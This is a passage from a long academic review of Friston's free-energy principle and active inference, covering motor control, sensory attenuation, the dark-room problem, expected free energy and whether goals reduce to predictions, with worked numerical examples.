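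In the knee-jerk reflex, the sensed muscle length changes while the prediction stays fixed. Adams and colleagues propose that in voluntary movement the prediction changes first. The motor cortex sends the spinal cord a prediction of what the muscle spindles would signal if the limb were already moving. The spinal cord compares this with their actual signal, and the error makes the motor neurons fire until the two match. *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics* describes the descending prediction as a set point for the reflex. This is very close to Powers's hierarchy of control loops, but Friston also claims that the set point comes from a generative model updated by Bayesian inference.

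The conventional theory of motor control gives the cortex a harder task. An "inverse model" calculates the muscle commands that would produce a desired result, and a "forward model" uses a copy of these commands to predict how the movement will feel. The account by Adams and colleagues needs no inverse model, because the reflex converts the predicted position into muscle force. For this reason, *Reflections on agranular architecture* suggests calling the descending signals "intentions" instead of "commands".

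Some of the difficulty remains, because the cortex still has to predict the whole course of the movement, and the arm has to be physically able to follow it. In one of Friston's simulations, a two-jointed arm reached a target smoothly because its generative model included an imaginary elastic band pulling the finger towards the target. Someone had to build that band into the model, and in an animal, evolution or learning would have to supply it.

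Errors in sight or hearing take a longer route, since a spinal reflex can't respond to a sound. If speakers hear themselves mispronounce a vowel, the brain must turn the error into new predictions about the tongue and jaw. *Active inference and speech motor control* contrasts this with DIVA, a rival model of speech in which auditory errors affect movement more directly. Stephan and colleagues describe homeostatic reflexes that fit the same pattern. For example, the release of a hormone cancels an error in body chemistry.

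### Precision, and why the brain must discount stillness

Before an arm moves, all its sensors signal that it is still. If the brain gave this evidence full weight, it would revise its prediction of movement, and the arm would stay where it was. The overly reliable temperature sensor causes the same problem.

Friston's solution is precision weighting. In the formula above, the estimate that minimises free energy is an average of the signal and the prior mean, weighted by their precisions:

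μ = (a y + b m) / (a + b)

If an arm is at 0°, a prior places it at 30°, and the sensory signal has nine times the precision of the prior, the estimate is 3°. A reflex that corrects the gap between signal and estimate then has only 3° to correct. If the brain reverses the weights, the estimate is 27° and the reflex has 27° to correct. In this simple model the arm would eventually reach 30° even with the original weights, because the estimate rises as the arm does. But the initial pull would be nine times weaker, and people don't hold the intention to lift an arm for long.

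Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, therefore argue that the brain must lower the precision of sensory evidence during movement. They describe this as attending away from the consequences of one's own acts, since the theory treats attention as an increase in the precision of selected errors. *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* also treats this attenuation as a condition for starting a movement. Friston suggests that precision corresponds to how strongly the neurons that signal errors respond to their inputs, and that chemicals such as dopamine may adjust it. However, the brain can't turn down the error everywhere, because the spinal cord still needs it to drive the muscle. The attenuation has to weaken the error's influence on the belief more than its influence on the reflex.

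### Testing the motor account

Adams and colleagues tested the account against anatomy. In the visual system, connections that run up the hierarchy are mostly "driving", meaning that they make their target neurons fire. Connections that run down it are mostly "modulatory", meaning that they change how their targets respond to other inputs. The motor cortex's descending connections should be driving if they carry commands, but should resemble the descending connections in vision if they carry predictions.

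Adams and colleagues compared the two systems using published findings, and the descending motor connections matched the modulatory type. They start in the deep layers of the cortex, branch widely, and act on cells with NMDA receptors, whose response depends on the cell's other inputs. But anatomists already knew that the descending connections looked unsuited to carrying commands, and the team set out to explain why, so the comparison tested their account only against known results.

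The anatomy can also be explained without inference. Adams and colleagues describe their reflex mechanism as a version of a 1963 proposal by the physiologist Ragnar Granit, in which descending signals set a reference value for the reflexes. A connection that sets a reference value could look the same whether the value came from Bayesian inference or from a chain of simple control loops. The findings therefore count against the idea that the cortex specifies muscle forces, but they don't favour Friston's account over Powers's.

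Experiments on touch test the discounting more directly. In the force-matching task, which Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues developed, a device presses on participants, who then try to reproduce the force either by pressing on themselves directly or by controlling a robot that presses on them. They press harder when they press directly, so a force they produce themselves must feel weaker than the same force from outside. Patients with schizophrenia show less of this effect and so match the force more accurately.

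Brown and colleagues explain the weaker sensation as a by-product of the lowered precision that lets the movement happen. The older explanation is that the forward model predicts the touch, leaving little error, and the brain registers a small error as a weak force. Brown and colleagues object that people are also less sensitive during movement to touches that the experimenter applies, which a copy of the motor command couldn't predict. The loss of sensitivity can begin up to 400 milliseconds before the movement. It also occurs when the person expects to touch something but never makes contact, even though this should produce a large error.

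Other results fit the forward model better. Delaying the touch, or rotating its direction relative to the movement, changes the strength of the effect, as expected if the brain compares the touch with a specific prediction. A defender of forward models could argue that one process dulls touch generally during movement and another cancels predicted touch. The experiments that Brown and colleagues cite would then reflect the first process, and the delay experiments the second. Brown and colleagues have to explain why a general drop in precision would depend on the timing and direction of the touch.

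The new result in Brown and colleagues' paper is a simulation rather than an experiment, and *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* describes a simulation of the same kind. The modellers gave a simulated subject a prior belief that it was about to produce a force, set the attenuation high, and then applied an outside force of the same size. Brown and colleagues report that their model reproduces the human results almost exactly, which shows that attenuation could produce the illusion. The patients are harder to explain, because on this theory someone who can't attenuate the evidence shouldn't be able to move. Brown and colleagues therefore also increase the precision of higher-level beliefs. This lets the simulated patient move but also makes it infer an outside force working against it, which resembles the delusion that someone else is controlling one's actions. The added change gives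 the model a second adjustable quantity, so the next step would be to measure both changes in the same patients.

The rubber hand illusion may offer another test. When people watch a fake hand being stroked in time with their own hidden hand, they start to feel that their hand is closer to the fake one. If the brain moves limbs by predicting their position, this felt drift might also move the real hand towards the fake one ("active drift"). *Enacting Proprioceptive Predictions in the Rubber Hand Illusion* points out that sensory attenuation could alter the relation between the felt drift and the active drift. It would therefore be hard to refute the theory with an experiment that didn't also measure attenuation, since a weak relation could be due either to attenuation or to the theory being wrong.

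### Four theories under one name

Writers often use "the free-energy principle" for a whole family of ideas, but evidence for one member can leave the others untouched.

The Bayesian brain hypothesis is that, in perception and decisions, the brain combines prior expectations with sensory evidence roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Experimenters can test it by making a signal less reliable and checking whether people rely on it less, but a theorist who can choose any prior after seeing the data can make the hypothesis fit many different results. The hypothesis doesn't specify how neurons do the calculation.

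Predictive coding implies that some neurons signal predictions and others signal errors, and that the connections going up the hierarchy differ in kind from those going down. If recordings showed no such division of labour, predictive coding would be wrong about the cortex, but the brain could still perform Bayesian inference by another method, such as drawing random samples of possible causes. The cortex could also use predictive coding for vision while the motor cortex issued ordinary commands.

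Active inference adds action, and the reflex account of movement is one version of it. That account is an empirical hypothesis, and the anatomical and force-matching evidence bears on it. A later version adds planning by scoring possible courses of action with a quantity called expected free energy. Engineers also use active inference to build agents, but a robot that runs on it is not evidence that animals do.

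Millidge and colleagues call predictive coding and active inference "process theories", which researchers derive from the more abstract free-energy principle by choosing a particular generative model, a family of beliefs and a method of inference. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, similarly describes predictive coding as following from the principle only "under certain assumptions". If an experiment contradicts a process theory, a defender can give up one of those assumptions and keep the principle. It seems that a biologist could refute the 2006 claim that organisms must minimise free energy by finding an organism that doesn't. The more recent claim is that an observer can construe a system as minimising free energy if it meets certain mathematical conditions. An experiment can show that an animal doesn't meet those conditions,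 but only a flaw in the mathematics could refute the claim.

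## Why would an agent that avoids surprise leave a dark room?

An animal can predict everything that happens in a dark, silent room. If action serves to keep surprisal low, an animal should find such a room and stay there until it starves, yet animals play, explore and walk out. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this puzzle in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

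Thornton presents the dark-room problem as a dilemma about the probabilities from which surprisal is calculated. If they are the frequencies of raw sensory data, an agent can best reduce surprisal by shutting the data out. If the agent may use any model, then for any behaviour there is some model that makes it unsurprising, and the claim that animals reduce surprisal becomes true by definition.

### Surprising for whom?

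Friston answers that the relevant quantity is the average surprisal of the signals under the animal's own model, which can be high even when the signals never vary. Suppose the model of a daylight animal gives light a probability of 0.95 and darkness 0.05, and outdoors the animal meets them in those proportions. In the dark room, the entropy of its signals is zero, but each moment of darkness has a surprisal of 3.00. Outdoors, the entropy and the average surprisal are both 0.20. An animal that minimised entropy would stay in the room, while one that minimised average surprisal would leave. For a cave animal the probabilities are reversed, and Friston and colleagues point out that such animals exist.

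As the animal starves, its blood glucose also falls to levels that are improbable under its model, so the surprisal of its internal signals rises however quiet the room is.

But Friston's answer works only if the model doesn't learn. If a week in the dark raised the model's probability of darkness to 0.99, the surprisal of darkness would fall to 0.01. Growing hunger is predictable too. The philosopher Colin Klein, quoted in Sun and Firestone's *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), remarks that he could lie in the room and correctly predict getting hungrier and hungrier until he died. Friston's answer therefore needs expectations that evidence can't revise, like the fixed priors that Stephan and colleagues attribute to homeostatic reflexes.

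### Is the answer built into the prior?

Sun and Firestone doubt that people have such expectations about their own behaviour, for example that they drink water when they're thirsty. Following Klein, they argue that thirsty people don't drink if they are fasting or learn that the water is unsafe, and seem to hold back by revising that prediction. A theorist could add exceptions for these cases, but nobody is born knowing about religious fasts, and with enough exceptions the prediction only describes what people do.

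Sun and Firestone also see a parallel with behaviourism. B. F. Skinner tried to explain all behaviour by reinforcement, and he proposed that people who talk to themselves when alone are reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky objected that this explanation was either false or so flexible that it would fit anything. Sun and Firestone make the same objection to "we leave dark rooms because we predict that we won't linger in them", since one could equally claim that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still.

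Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), reply that useful predictions must be optimistic. An animal may keep expecting adequate glucose throughout a famine, and it forages because that expectation persists. They consider the theory testable because, once a researcher has specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, all its other behaviour must follow from reducing long-term prediction error.

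In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone respond by adding an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that every bodily variable stays where it should be. They doubt that anyone would stay even then. This "Homeostatic Room" raises the same problem for Keramati and Gutkin, whose agent can't earn reward from a fall in drive once all its variables are at their set points. Van de Cruys and colleagues could add optimistic predictions about seeing friends or going on hikes. Sun and Firestone object that a prediction only counts as optimistic if the person wants the outcome, so adding such predictions would bring back the desires that predictions were meant to replace.

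Pessimistic predictions cause a further problem. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may take less cash to the bar to prevent this. If predictions drove people to fulfil them, this one would make the person drink more. Active inference can handle this by keeping the forecast and the preference in separate distributions, as the mathematics below does, but then the "prediction" that drives action is a preference rather than a prediction of what will happen.

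The charge of triviality seems right for only some priors. A researcher could measure the body temperature at which a mouse starts to shiver, treat it as part of the mouse's prior, and predict how soon the mouse will leave a cold, dark box, and that prediction could fail. A prior for dancing can't be tested this way, because the only evidence for it is the dancing itself.

Thornton imagines four camera robots at a football ground to show how much depends on the prior. All four see a pink blob. One expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. Another expects texture and wanders until it finds a tartan flag. A robot with a human-like model of the world recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston replies that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average free energy in its environment. Clark objects that a single woodland supports many species,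 each adapted in its own way, and he can't see how the principle could pick the best one. Friston thinks one could rank them by average surprisal, but that ranking looks like a poor guide to fitness. A cave animal that correctly expects darkness 99 per cent of the time has an average surprisal of 0.06, against 0.20 for the daylight animal above, but that doesn't mean it leaves more descendants.

Klein concludes in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) that solutions within predictive coding are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. He allows that the free-energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of real organisms. In an unpublished note, *Predictive Processing* (2020), he adds an argument about speed. If one level of the brain sends the next only the error in its guess, a crude error signal takes many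 rounds to correct a bad guess, which is too slow for an animal facing a lion, while a detailed one carries as much information as the original signal.

### Seeking information

An agent can have a reason to leave a dark room without having a reason to explore. A daylight animal, for example, could satisfy the prior above by sitting in a bright, empty field. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) rightly treat the two questions separately in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*. In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent which minimises prediction error over the long term must learn about its surroundings, even if this raises the error for a while. Active inference expresses this idea through expected free energy, the quantity it uses to score plans.

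Let π be a plan, meaning a sequence of actions. From its generative model, the agent predicts the hidden states that the plan would lead to, q(x | π), and the outcomes it would observe, q(y | π). A separate distribution, c(y), is its prior preference, which gives high probability to the outcomes the agent seeks. The agent combines the two in a biased model of the future:

b(x, y) = c(y) q(x | y, π)

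In this model, outcomes occur as often as the agent prefers, and each outcome is evidence about the hidden state in the usual way. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, define the expected free energy of a plan at one time step as

G(π) = Σ q(x, y | π) [ ln q(x | π) − ln b(x, y) ]

where the sum runs over all states and outcomes. The agent adds up G over the steps of a plan and favours the plan with the lowest total. Substituting the formula for b and collecting the terms that contain x gives

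G(π) = −Σ q(y | π) ln c(y) − Σ q(y | π) D( q(x | y, π) ‖ q(x | π) )

The first term is a cross-entropy, the average surprisal of the predicted outcomes under the agent's preferences. It is low if the plan leads to preferred outcomes, so "preference cost" is a convenient name for it. The second sum is the expected information gain, or how far the outcome would shift the agent's belief on average. This gain is subtracted, so an agent that minimises G seeks information.

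The same quantity has another useful form. Let H stand for entropy. A cross-entropy is an entropy plus a KL divergence, so

preference cost = H[q(y | π)] + D( q(y | π) ‖ c(y) )

The expected information gain also equals the amount by which knowing the hidden state would reduce uncertainty about the outcome:

information gain = H[q(y | π)] − Σ q(x | π) H[p(y | x)]

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels H[q(y | π)] and leaves

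G(π) = D( q(y | π) ‖ c(y) ) + Σ q(x | π) H[p(y | x)]

The divergence is called risk, and it measures how far the predicted outcomes depart from the preferred ones. The remaining sum is ambiguity, the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. (The two forms are equal if the agent's updated beliefs are exact posteriors.)

### Checking a marker first

Suppose a hungry animal stands at a fork. One arm provides food 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, but the animal does not know which is which. A marker nearby always points to the better arm. The animal can look at the marker or enter an arm, and once it enters an arm it has to stay there. Its preferences are 0.70 for food, 0.04 for finding nothing, and 0.13 for each of the two directions the marker can point.

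If it enters an arm now, it has an even chance of finding food, so its preference cost is −(0.5 ln 0.70 + 0.5 ln 0.04) = 1.79. The result would also be evidence about which arm is better, with an information gain of 0.37. Looking at the marker has a higher preference cost, −ln 0.13 = 2.04, but it would show for certain which arm is better, with an information gain of ln 2, or 0.69.

| Option | Preference cost | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
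|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking: enter an arm | 1.79 | 0.37 | 1.09 | 0.33 | 1.42 |
| Before looking: look at the marker | 2.04 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 0 | 1.35 |
| After looking: enter the better arm | 0.64 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| After looking: look again | 2.04 | 0 | 2.04 | 0 | 2.04 |

(Rounding accounts for the small mismatch in the third row.)

The animal first looks at the marker and then enters the better arm. It doesn't look twice, because a second look would give it no new information. If it had scored its first move only by how well the expected outcome matched its preferences, it would have guessed which arm to enter.

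However, an agent can also check the marker just to get the food, without valuing information for its own sake. If it plans both steps together and allows for what it will do once it has seen the marker, looking first has a total preference cost of 2.04 + 0.64 = 2.68, compared with 3.58 for entering an arm and staying there for both steps. Millidge and colleagues explain that the usual version of expected free energy doesn't allow this kind of planning because it treats the time steps as independent. The information term makes up for this, but it rewards all information about the hidden states in the model, useful or not.

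An animal that enters a dark room may have something to learn there at first, but the expected information gain soon falls to zero, while an unexplored world outside offers more. This motive to leave fades as the animal gets to know the outside world too, and then only its preferences keep it out of the room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* claims that expected free energy "elegantly solves the dark-room problem", but the reason it gives is Friston's original answer, that humans don't expect to spend long in dark rooms.

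Sun and Firestone raise a similar difficulty for Seth and colleagues. People replay favourite songs and reread poems they know by heart, which teaches them little, and terminally ill people take the trip they always wanted, although they have little time left to use what they learn. Sun and Firestone also object that "long-term" could mean a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail. They defend the free-energy principle as a framework that generates testable models, for example of where people move their eyes, and not as a hypothesis to test in its own right.

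### Where prior preferences come from

The animal at the fork prefers food to an empty arm because the example assigns food a probability of 0.70. Engineers can set an active inference agent's preferences the same way, but the theory needs another explanation for where an animal's preferences come from.

Evolution is the obvious source of expectations about bodily needs. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest that natural selection has given animals innate priors against low blood sugar and dehydration. Friston also counts the form of the body as part of the model, so the wavelengths an eye responds to amount to an assumption about the available light. Van de Cruys and colleagues add several kinds of learning. They explain habits by arguing that repeating an action makes predictions of it more precise, and they say that children adopt goals from parents and peers. They propose that a hunger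 striker's ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than the signals of hunger.

Evolution doesn't explain why one person looks forward to a feast and another to a day of solitary meditation. Learning can explain such differences. But if animals learned to prefer whatever they met most often, one raised in a dark room would come to prefer darkness, and a chronically ill patient would come to prefer illness. The theory therefore needs a rule to distinguish the regularities an animal merely learns to expect from those it acts to maintain.

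Van de Cruys and colleagues propose that precision determines whether an agent acts to fulfil an expectation or revises it, and they treat expectations about when to do each as part of the generative model. They describe a child who thinks of herself as brilliant at mathematics, finds that she isn't, and lowers her expectations. Their account would equally allow for her studying harder instead. To predict which she will do, a researcher would have to measure the precision of her belief beforehand. Placebo research comes closest to such a test. In the studies Van de Cruys and colleagues cite, pain relief changes when experimenters manipulate how confidently people expect it.

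### Does curiosity follow from minimising free energy?

Friston usually justifies expected free energy by arguing that an agent that minimises free energy must expect its own plans to do so, because otherwise it would choose plans that raise free energy. Since it can't know future outcomes, it has to use the free energy it expects. Millidge and colleagues point out that this argument requires a definition of the free energy of a future outcome, and that there is more than one.

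The most direct definition takes the variational free energy the agent would have after each possible outcome and averages it over the outcomes the agent predicts. They call this the free energy of the future:

FEF(π) = Σ q(x, y | π) [ ln q(x | y, π) − ln b(x, y) ]

The only difference from G is that this formula uses the agent's belief after the outcome, q(x | y, π), where G uses its belief beforehand, q(x | π). Subtracting one formula from the other gives

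G(π) = FEF(π) − expected information gain

Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information-seeking term in G is there "by construction". They also argue that an agent minimising FEF would explore as little as possible, because FEF can be split into two parts, one of which penalises information gain as variational free energy penalises complexity. The effect of this penalty depends on how the preferences enter the biased model. With the model used at the fork, the other part of FEF cancels the penalty exactly, so FEF equals the preference cost and neither rewards nor penalises information gain.

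Another problem with G is that it normally lies below the expected surprisal of future outcomes under the agent's preferences, so reducing G needn't reduce that surprisal. Lowering variational free energy is worthwhile because it is an upper bound on surprisal, and FEF is likewise an upper bound on the expected surprisal of future outcomes. At the fork, the animal that minimises G looks at the marker, even though that option has the higher expected surprisal at that step (2.04 against 1.79).

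Millidge and colleagues propose a third objective, the free energy of the expected future, or FEEF. It is the KL divergence from the future the agent predicts to the future it prefers:

FEEF(π) = Σ q(x, y | π) [ ln q(x, y | π) − ln b(x, y) ]

FEEF contains the same information term as G. Unlike G, it becomes ordinary variational free energy once the outcome is known, so an agent could use one objective for both perception and planning. Millidge and colleagues suggest it as a fairly simple replacement for G, but the two can lead to different actions. In the model used here, FEEF equals the risk term alone, so it leaves out the ambiguity that counted against entering an arm.

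| Objective | Enter an arm | Look at the marker | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy, G | 1.42 | 1.35 | Look |
| Free energy of the future, FEF | 1.79 | 2.04 | Enter |
| Free energy of the expected future, FEEF | 1.09 | 1.35 | Enter |

In the same year, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley published the reply to Sun and Firestone with Seth. In it, they argue that the information-seeking terms "arise naturally" from the mathematics when an agent plans over time. This is hard to reconcile with the result about FEF. The two-step calculation at the fork shows that planning ahead can make an agent look for useful information, but that calculation links the steps together. Millidge and colleagues suggest that a principled account of exploration will probably have to do the same, whereas the standard formula separates the steps and adds a reward for information.

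Researchers have continued to look for a derivation. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, derives planning by expected free energy as a case of minimising variational free energy, so that a single objective covers perception, learning, planning and control. One simple way to get a result of this kind is to let the agent infer its own plan, starting from a prior over plans, p(π). Its free energy is then

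F = Σ q(π) [ ln q(π) − ln p(π) + FEF(π) ]

If p(π) is proportional to the exponential of the plan's expected information gain, then −ln p(π) subtracts that gain from FEF, and the bracket becomes ln q(π) + G(π) plus a constant. Minimising variational free energy then favours exactly the plans with low expected free energy. But the agent is curious only because its prior favours informative plans, much as the daylight animal left the dark room because its prior favoured light. This derivation would explain an animal's curiosity only if we had a reason other than the curiosity itself to think the animal has that prior.

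## Is a goal the same thing as a prediction?

The prior preference of an active inference agent is a goal written as a probability distribution. Economists and engineers usually write a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and assume that a rational agent chooses the action with the highest average utility. A simple formula converts one form into the other without changing the agent's choices. The formula shows that a goal can be written in either form, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim, made by some defenders of the free-energy principle, that to want an outcome is to predict it.

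### From utility to probability

Let U(y) be the utility of an outcome y. The corresponding target distribution is

c(y) = exp(U(y)) / Z

where Z, the sum of exp(U(y)) over all outcomes, makes the probabilities add up to one. The surprisal of an outcome under this target is ln Z − U(y). Averaging over the outcomes that the agent predicts from a plan π gives

−Σ q(y | π) ln c(y) = ln Z − Σ q(y | π) U(y)

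The left side is the cross-entropy of the predicted outcomes, measured against the target. The sum on the right is the plan's expected utility. Z is the same for every plan, so the plan with the lowest cross-entropy also has the highest expected utility.

Suppose a customer assigns a utility of 2 to coffee, 1 to tea and 0 to going without. Then Z is 11.1, and the target probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. One café has coffee 60 per cent of the time and otherwise nothing, which gives an expected utility of 1.2 and a cross-entropy of 1.21. Another always has tea, which gives an expected utility of 1 and a cross-entropy of 1.41. The customer prefers the first café on either measure.

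Cross-entropy also measures the length of a description. An efficient code uses short labels for probable outcomes and long labels for improbable ones, about −log₂ c(y) bits for each. In a code built for the customer's target, coffee takes 0.6 bits, tea takes 2.0 and going without takes 3.5. Fractions of a bit make sense when one message covers many outcomes. We can therefore think of a utility maximiser as an agent that makes the world easy to describe in a code fixed in advance.

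The target probabilities needn't be forecasts. Utilities have no natural unit, so doubling all three leaves the customer's choices unchanged but changes the target to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. We therefore can't tell from the customer's choices which target is right, or whether the customer has one at all.

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, worked in the opposite direction, from probabilities to utilities. They start with a system whose outcomes have known probabilities and require its utilities to be real numbers that add up when events combine. For example, the utility of a coffee and a croissant is the utility of the coffee plus that of the croissant once one has the coffee, apart from a constant. They also require a more probable event to have a higher utility. Because the probabilities of combined events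 multiply while utilities add, the only conversion that meets these requirements is a logarithm:

U = α ln P + β

where α is any positive number and β is any constant.

The theorem gives the exact form of the link between desirability and probability, but the requirement that more probable events have higher utility already assumes that link. Ortega and Braun describe this requirement as a teleological interpretation, in which one event is more probable than another because it is more desirable. That is reasonable for a system that controls its outcomes, but a commuter who is late four days in five doesn't prefer to be late.

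### Maximising a target or matching it

An agent with a target distribution could also minimise the KL divergence from its predicted outcomes to the target, which is the risk term in expected free energy. This can lead to different behaviour. Suppose the target gives outcome A a probability of 0.9 and outcome B 0.1, and the agent can choose how often A happens.

| How often A happens | Cross-entropy | Entropy | KL divergence |
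|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 90 per cent of the time | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Half the time | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |

Cross-entropy is lowest when A always happens, while KL divergence is lowest when A happens exactly 90 per cent of the time. If A is a warm house and B a cold one, an agent that minimises cross-entropy heats the house every day, but one that minimises KL divergence leaves it cold one day in ten, even though it could heat it. The two measures differ by the entropy of the outcomes, so they rank plans the same way if every plan leaves the outcome equally uncertain.

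Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, call these the evidence objective and the divergence objective. In a simulation, they gave an agent a target distribution with two peaks. The agent's predicted outcomes clustered tightly around the higher peak under the evidence objective, but matched the whole distribution almost perfectly under the divergence objective.

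Millidge and colleagues argue that minimising a divergence produces probability matching. When one option pays off 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, people often choose the worse option about one time in ten, although they would earn more by never choosing it. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration may be worth the lost earnings in a changing environment.

The explanation works if the target is a distribution over the choices themselves, but less easily if it is a distribution over payoffs. Someone who chooses the better option 90 per cent of the time is paid 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so a payoff target would have to give payment a probability of exactly 0.82. If that probability were 0.9 or more, the divergence would be lowest when the person always chose the better option. To test the explanation, a researcher would need evidence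 about the target other than the choices being explained.

Some proponents of active inference claim that expected utility theory is a special case of it. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, tests this claim with a paraglider choosing between two mountains. One is 1 km high, and the climb succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The other is 1.5 km high, and the climb succeeds 40 per cent of the time. A failed climb has a utility of zero. If utility equals height in kilometres, the mountains have the same expected utility, 0.6, and the same KL divergence from the target, so a utility maximiser and an active inference agent are both indifferent. Kuhn notes that a utility maximiser can break the tie by being averse to risk, which here means giving the extra half-kilometre a utility of less than 0.5. But an active inference agent could break its tie too, by building its target from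 the same risk-averse utility function.

Adding a 0.7 km hill that the paraglider always climbs safely makes the difference clearer. The hill has the higher expected utility, so an agent that minimises cross-entropy chooses it. The KL divergence is 1.62 for the hill and 1.05 for either mountain, so an agent that minimises divergence chooses a mountain and risks the chasm. The mountains have a lower divergence because their outcomes are less predictable. In terms of expected free energy, the agent gains information by finding out whether it fell. If all the utilities were ten times larger, the divergence-minimising agent would also choose the hill. Rescaling the utilities can therefore reverse its choice, although it makes no difference to a utility maximiser.

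An agent might still have a reason to accept some randomness. Ortega and Braun show that the probabilities in their theory maximise expected utility plus α times the entropy of the outcomes. As α approaches zero, the system settles on its best outcome. They treat this as a model of bounded rationality, in which finding the best action takes effort and an agent may do better to save some of it. Kuhn builds on this idea and finds that a utility maximiser with limited capacity for deliberation makes exactly the same choices as an active inference agent when the state of the world is visible, and slightly different ones when part of it is hidden.

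### Which goals fit the form?

Reaching an expected state sounds like a modest goal, perhaps because the usual example is body temperature. If n is a temperature in °C and U = −(n − 37)², the target distribution is a bell curve centred on 37 with a standard deviation of about 0.7. An agent with this goal has nothing more to do once the temperature is securely at 37 °C.

Let n be the number of coins in a miser's hoard and let U = n. If the hoard can grow without limit, the sum of exp(n) is infinite and no target distribution exists. (One can still compare plans with finite expected utilities, because only differences in utility matter.) But if the world contains at most a million coins, the sum is finite and the target distribution exists. It assigns a probability of 0.63 to owning all million coins and 0.95 to owning at least 999,998. The miser is then also reducing the distance from an "expected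 state", in which he owns all or nearly all the coins in the world. Writing a goal in this form therefore places almost no limit on how much an agent wants.

Converting goals into probabilities doesn't imply self-preservation either. If a guided missile has a utility of 10 for exploding at its destination and 0 for anything else, its target distribution assigns probability 0.99995 to a state in which the missile no longer exists. An animal's target distribution favours its own survival because of how evolution shaped its goals.

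A target also doesn't have to be something the agent stores, as the earlier thermostat example shows. Even when the agent does store it, the target c(y) has a different role from the forecast q(y | π). A lottery player's target may give winning a high probability while the forecast gives it one in ten million, and the player's decision to buy a ticket depends on both.

### Direction of fit

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference between these roles in *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might contain the same words, but if the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper should change the basket, whereas if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective should change the list.

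Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. Beliefs should change to fit the world, while desires motivate people to change the world to fit them. On the Humean theory of motivation, an action requires both, because a belief alone doesn't move anyone to act. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) examines whether prediction-based theories of the brain can do without desires.

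In these theories, a prediction can have either direction of fit, depending on its precision relative to the evidence, as with the prediction that raises an arm. If a prediction of body temperature is infinitely precise, no reading can change it, so it carries no information about the body's actual temperature. It works as a set point, although it is still a "belief" in the mathematical sense.

Giving more weight to a prediction means giving less weight to the evidence against it. The main objection in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) is that a single state strong enough to act as a desire therefore can't also be a belief that responds to evidence. In their example, one state can't represent both that a person's hand is at their side and that they would like it to be holding a mug. The motor theory described earlier deals with this by reducing the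 weight of sensory evidence during movement. But Yon and colleagues point out that people notice and correct unexpected disturbances while reaching for something.

A hierarchy helps because one level could represent the goal while another tracks the hand. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but argue that at least one must. They also cite cases in which people feel a strong urge but only weakly predict a good result. People with addictions may expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to perform actions that they believe have no effect.

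Junker and colleagues argue that expected free energy already distinguishes goals from predictions. The standard computer models use separate tables for what the agent expects to observe in each state, how actions change the state, and which outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that prefers to see red but only ever encounters blue will learn to expect blue and still prefer red. Because its preferences guide its choice of plan and don't change when its beliefs about the world do, Junker and colleagues conclude that they are desires, although the literature often calls them prior beliefs.

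The distinction between a goal and a prediction disappears if the agent learns its preferences the way it learns its beliefs. Junker and colleagues discuss 2021 simulations by Noor Sajid and colleagues, in which an agent comes to prefer the outcomes it has observed most often. When the agent met obstacles more often than its goal, it learned to prefer obstacles and sought them out. Junker and colleagues compare the agent to a visitor to an Italian village who picks dishes at random, happens to eat spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that it must be their favourite dish. But people can dislike a dish after one bite, however often they go on to eat it.

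Klein made a related point in 2020 about thirsty people who learn that their water is unsafe. They need to revise a goal, but they can't do this by ordinary Bayesian updating, because a long spell of thirst would then count as evidence against "I drink when I'm thirsty". Junker and colleagues likewise conclude that an agent can store preferences as probabilities but needs a separate way to learn them.

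### Inferring a plan from its success

Engineers have also tried to treat pursuing a goal as a kind of inference. In a method called planning as inference, an agent assumes that it has succeeded, though it has not observed this, and infers what it probably did. For example, a traveller could assume that they arrived on time and infer which train they took. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) traces the method to work by Hagai Attias in 2003.

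To allow for degrees of success, the model includes an imaginary success signal that is more likely after better outcomes, with a probability proportional to exp(U(y)). Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each action, a:

p(a | success) ∝ p(a) Σ p(y | a) exp(U(y))

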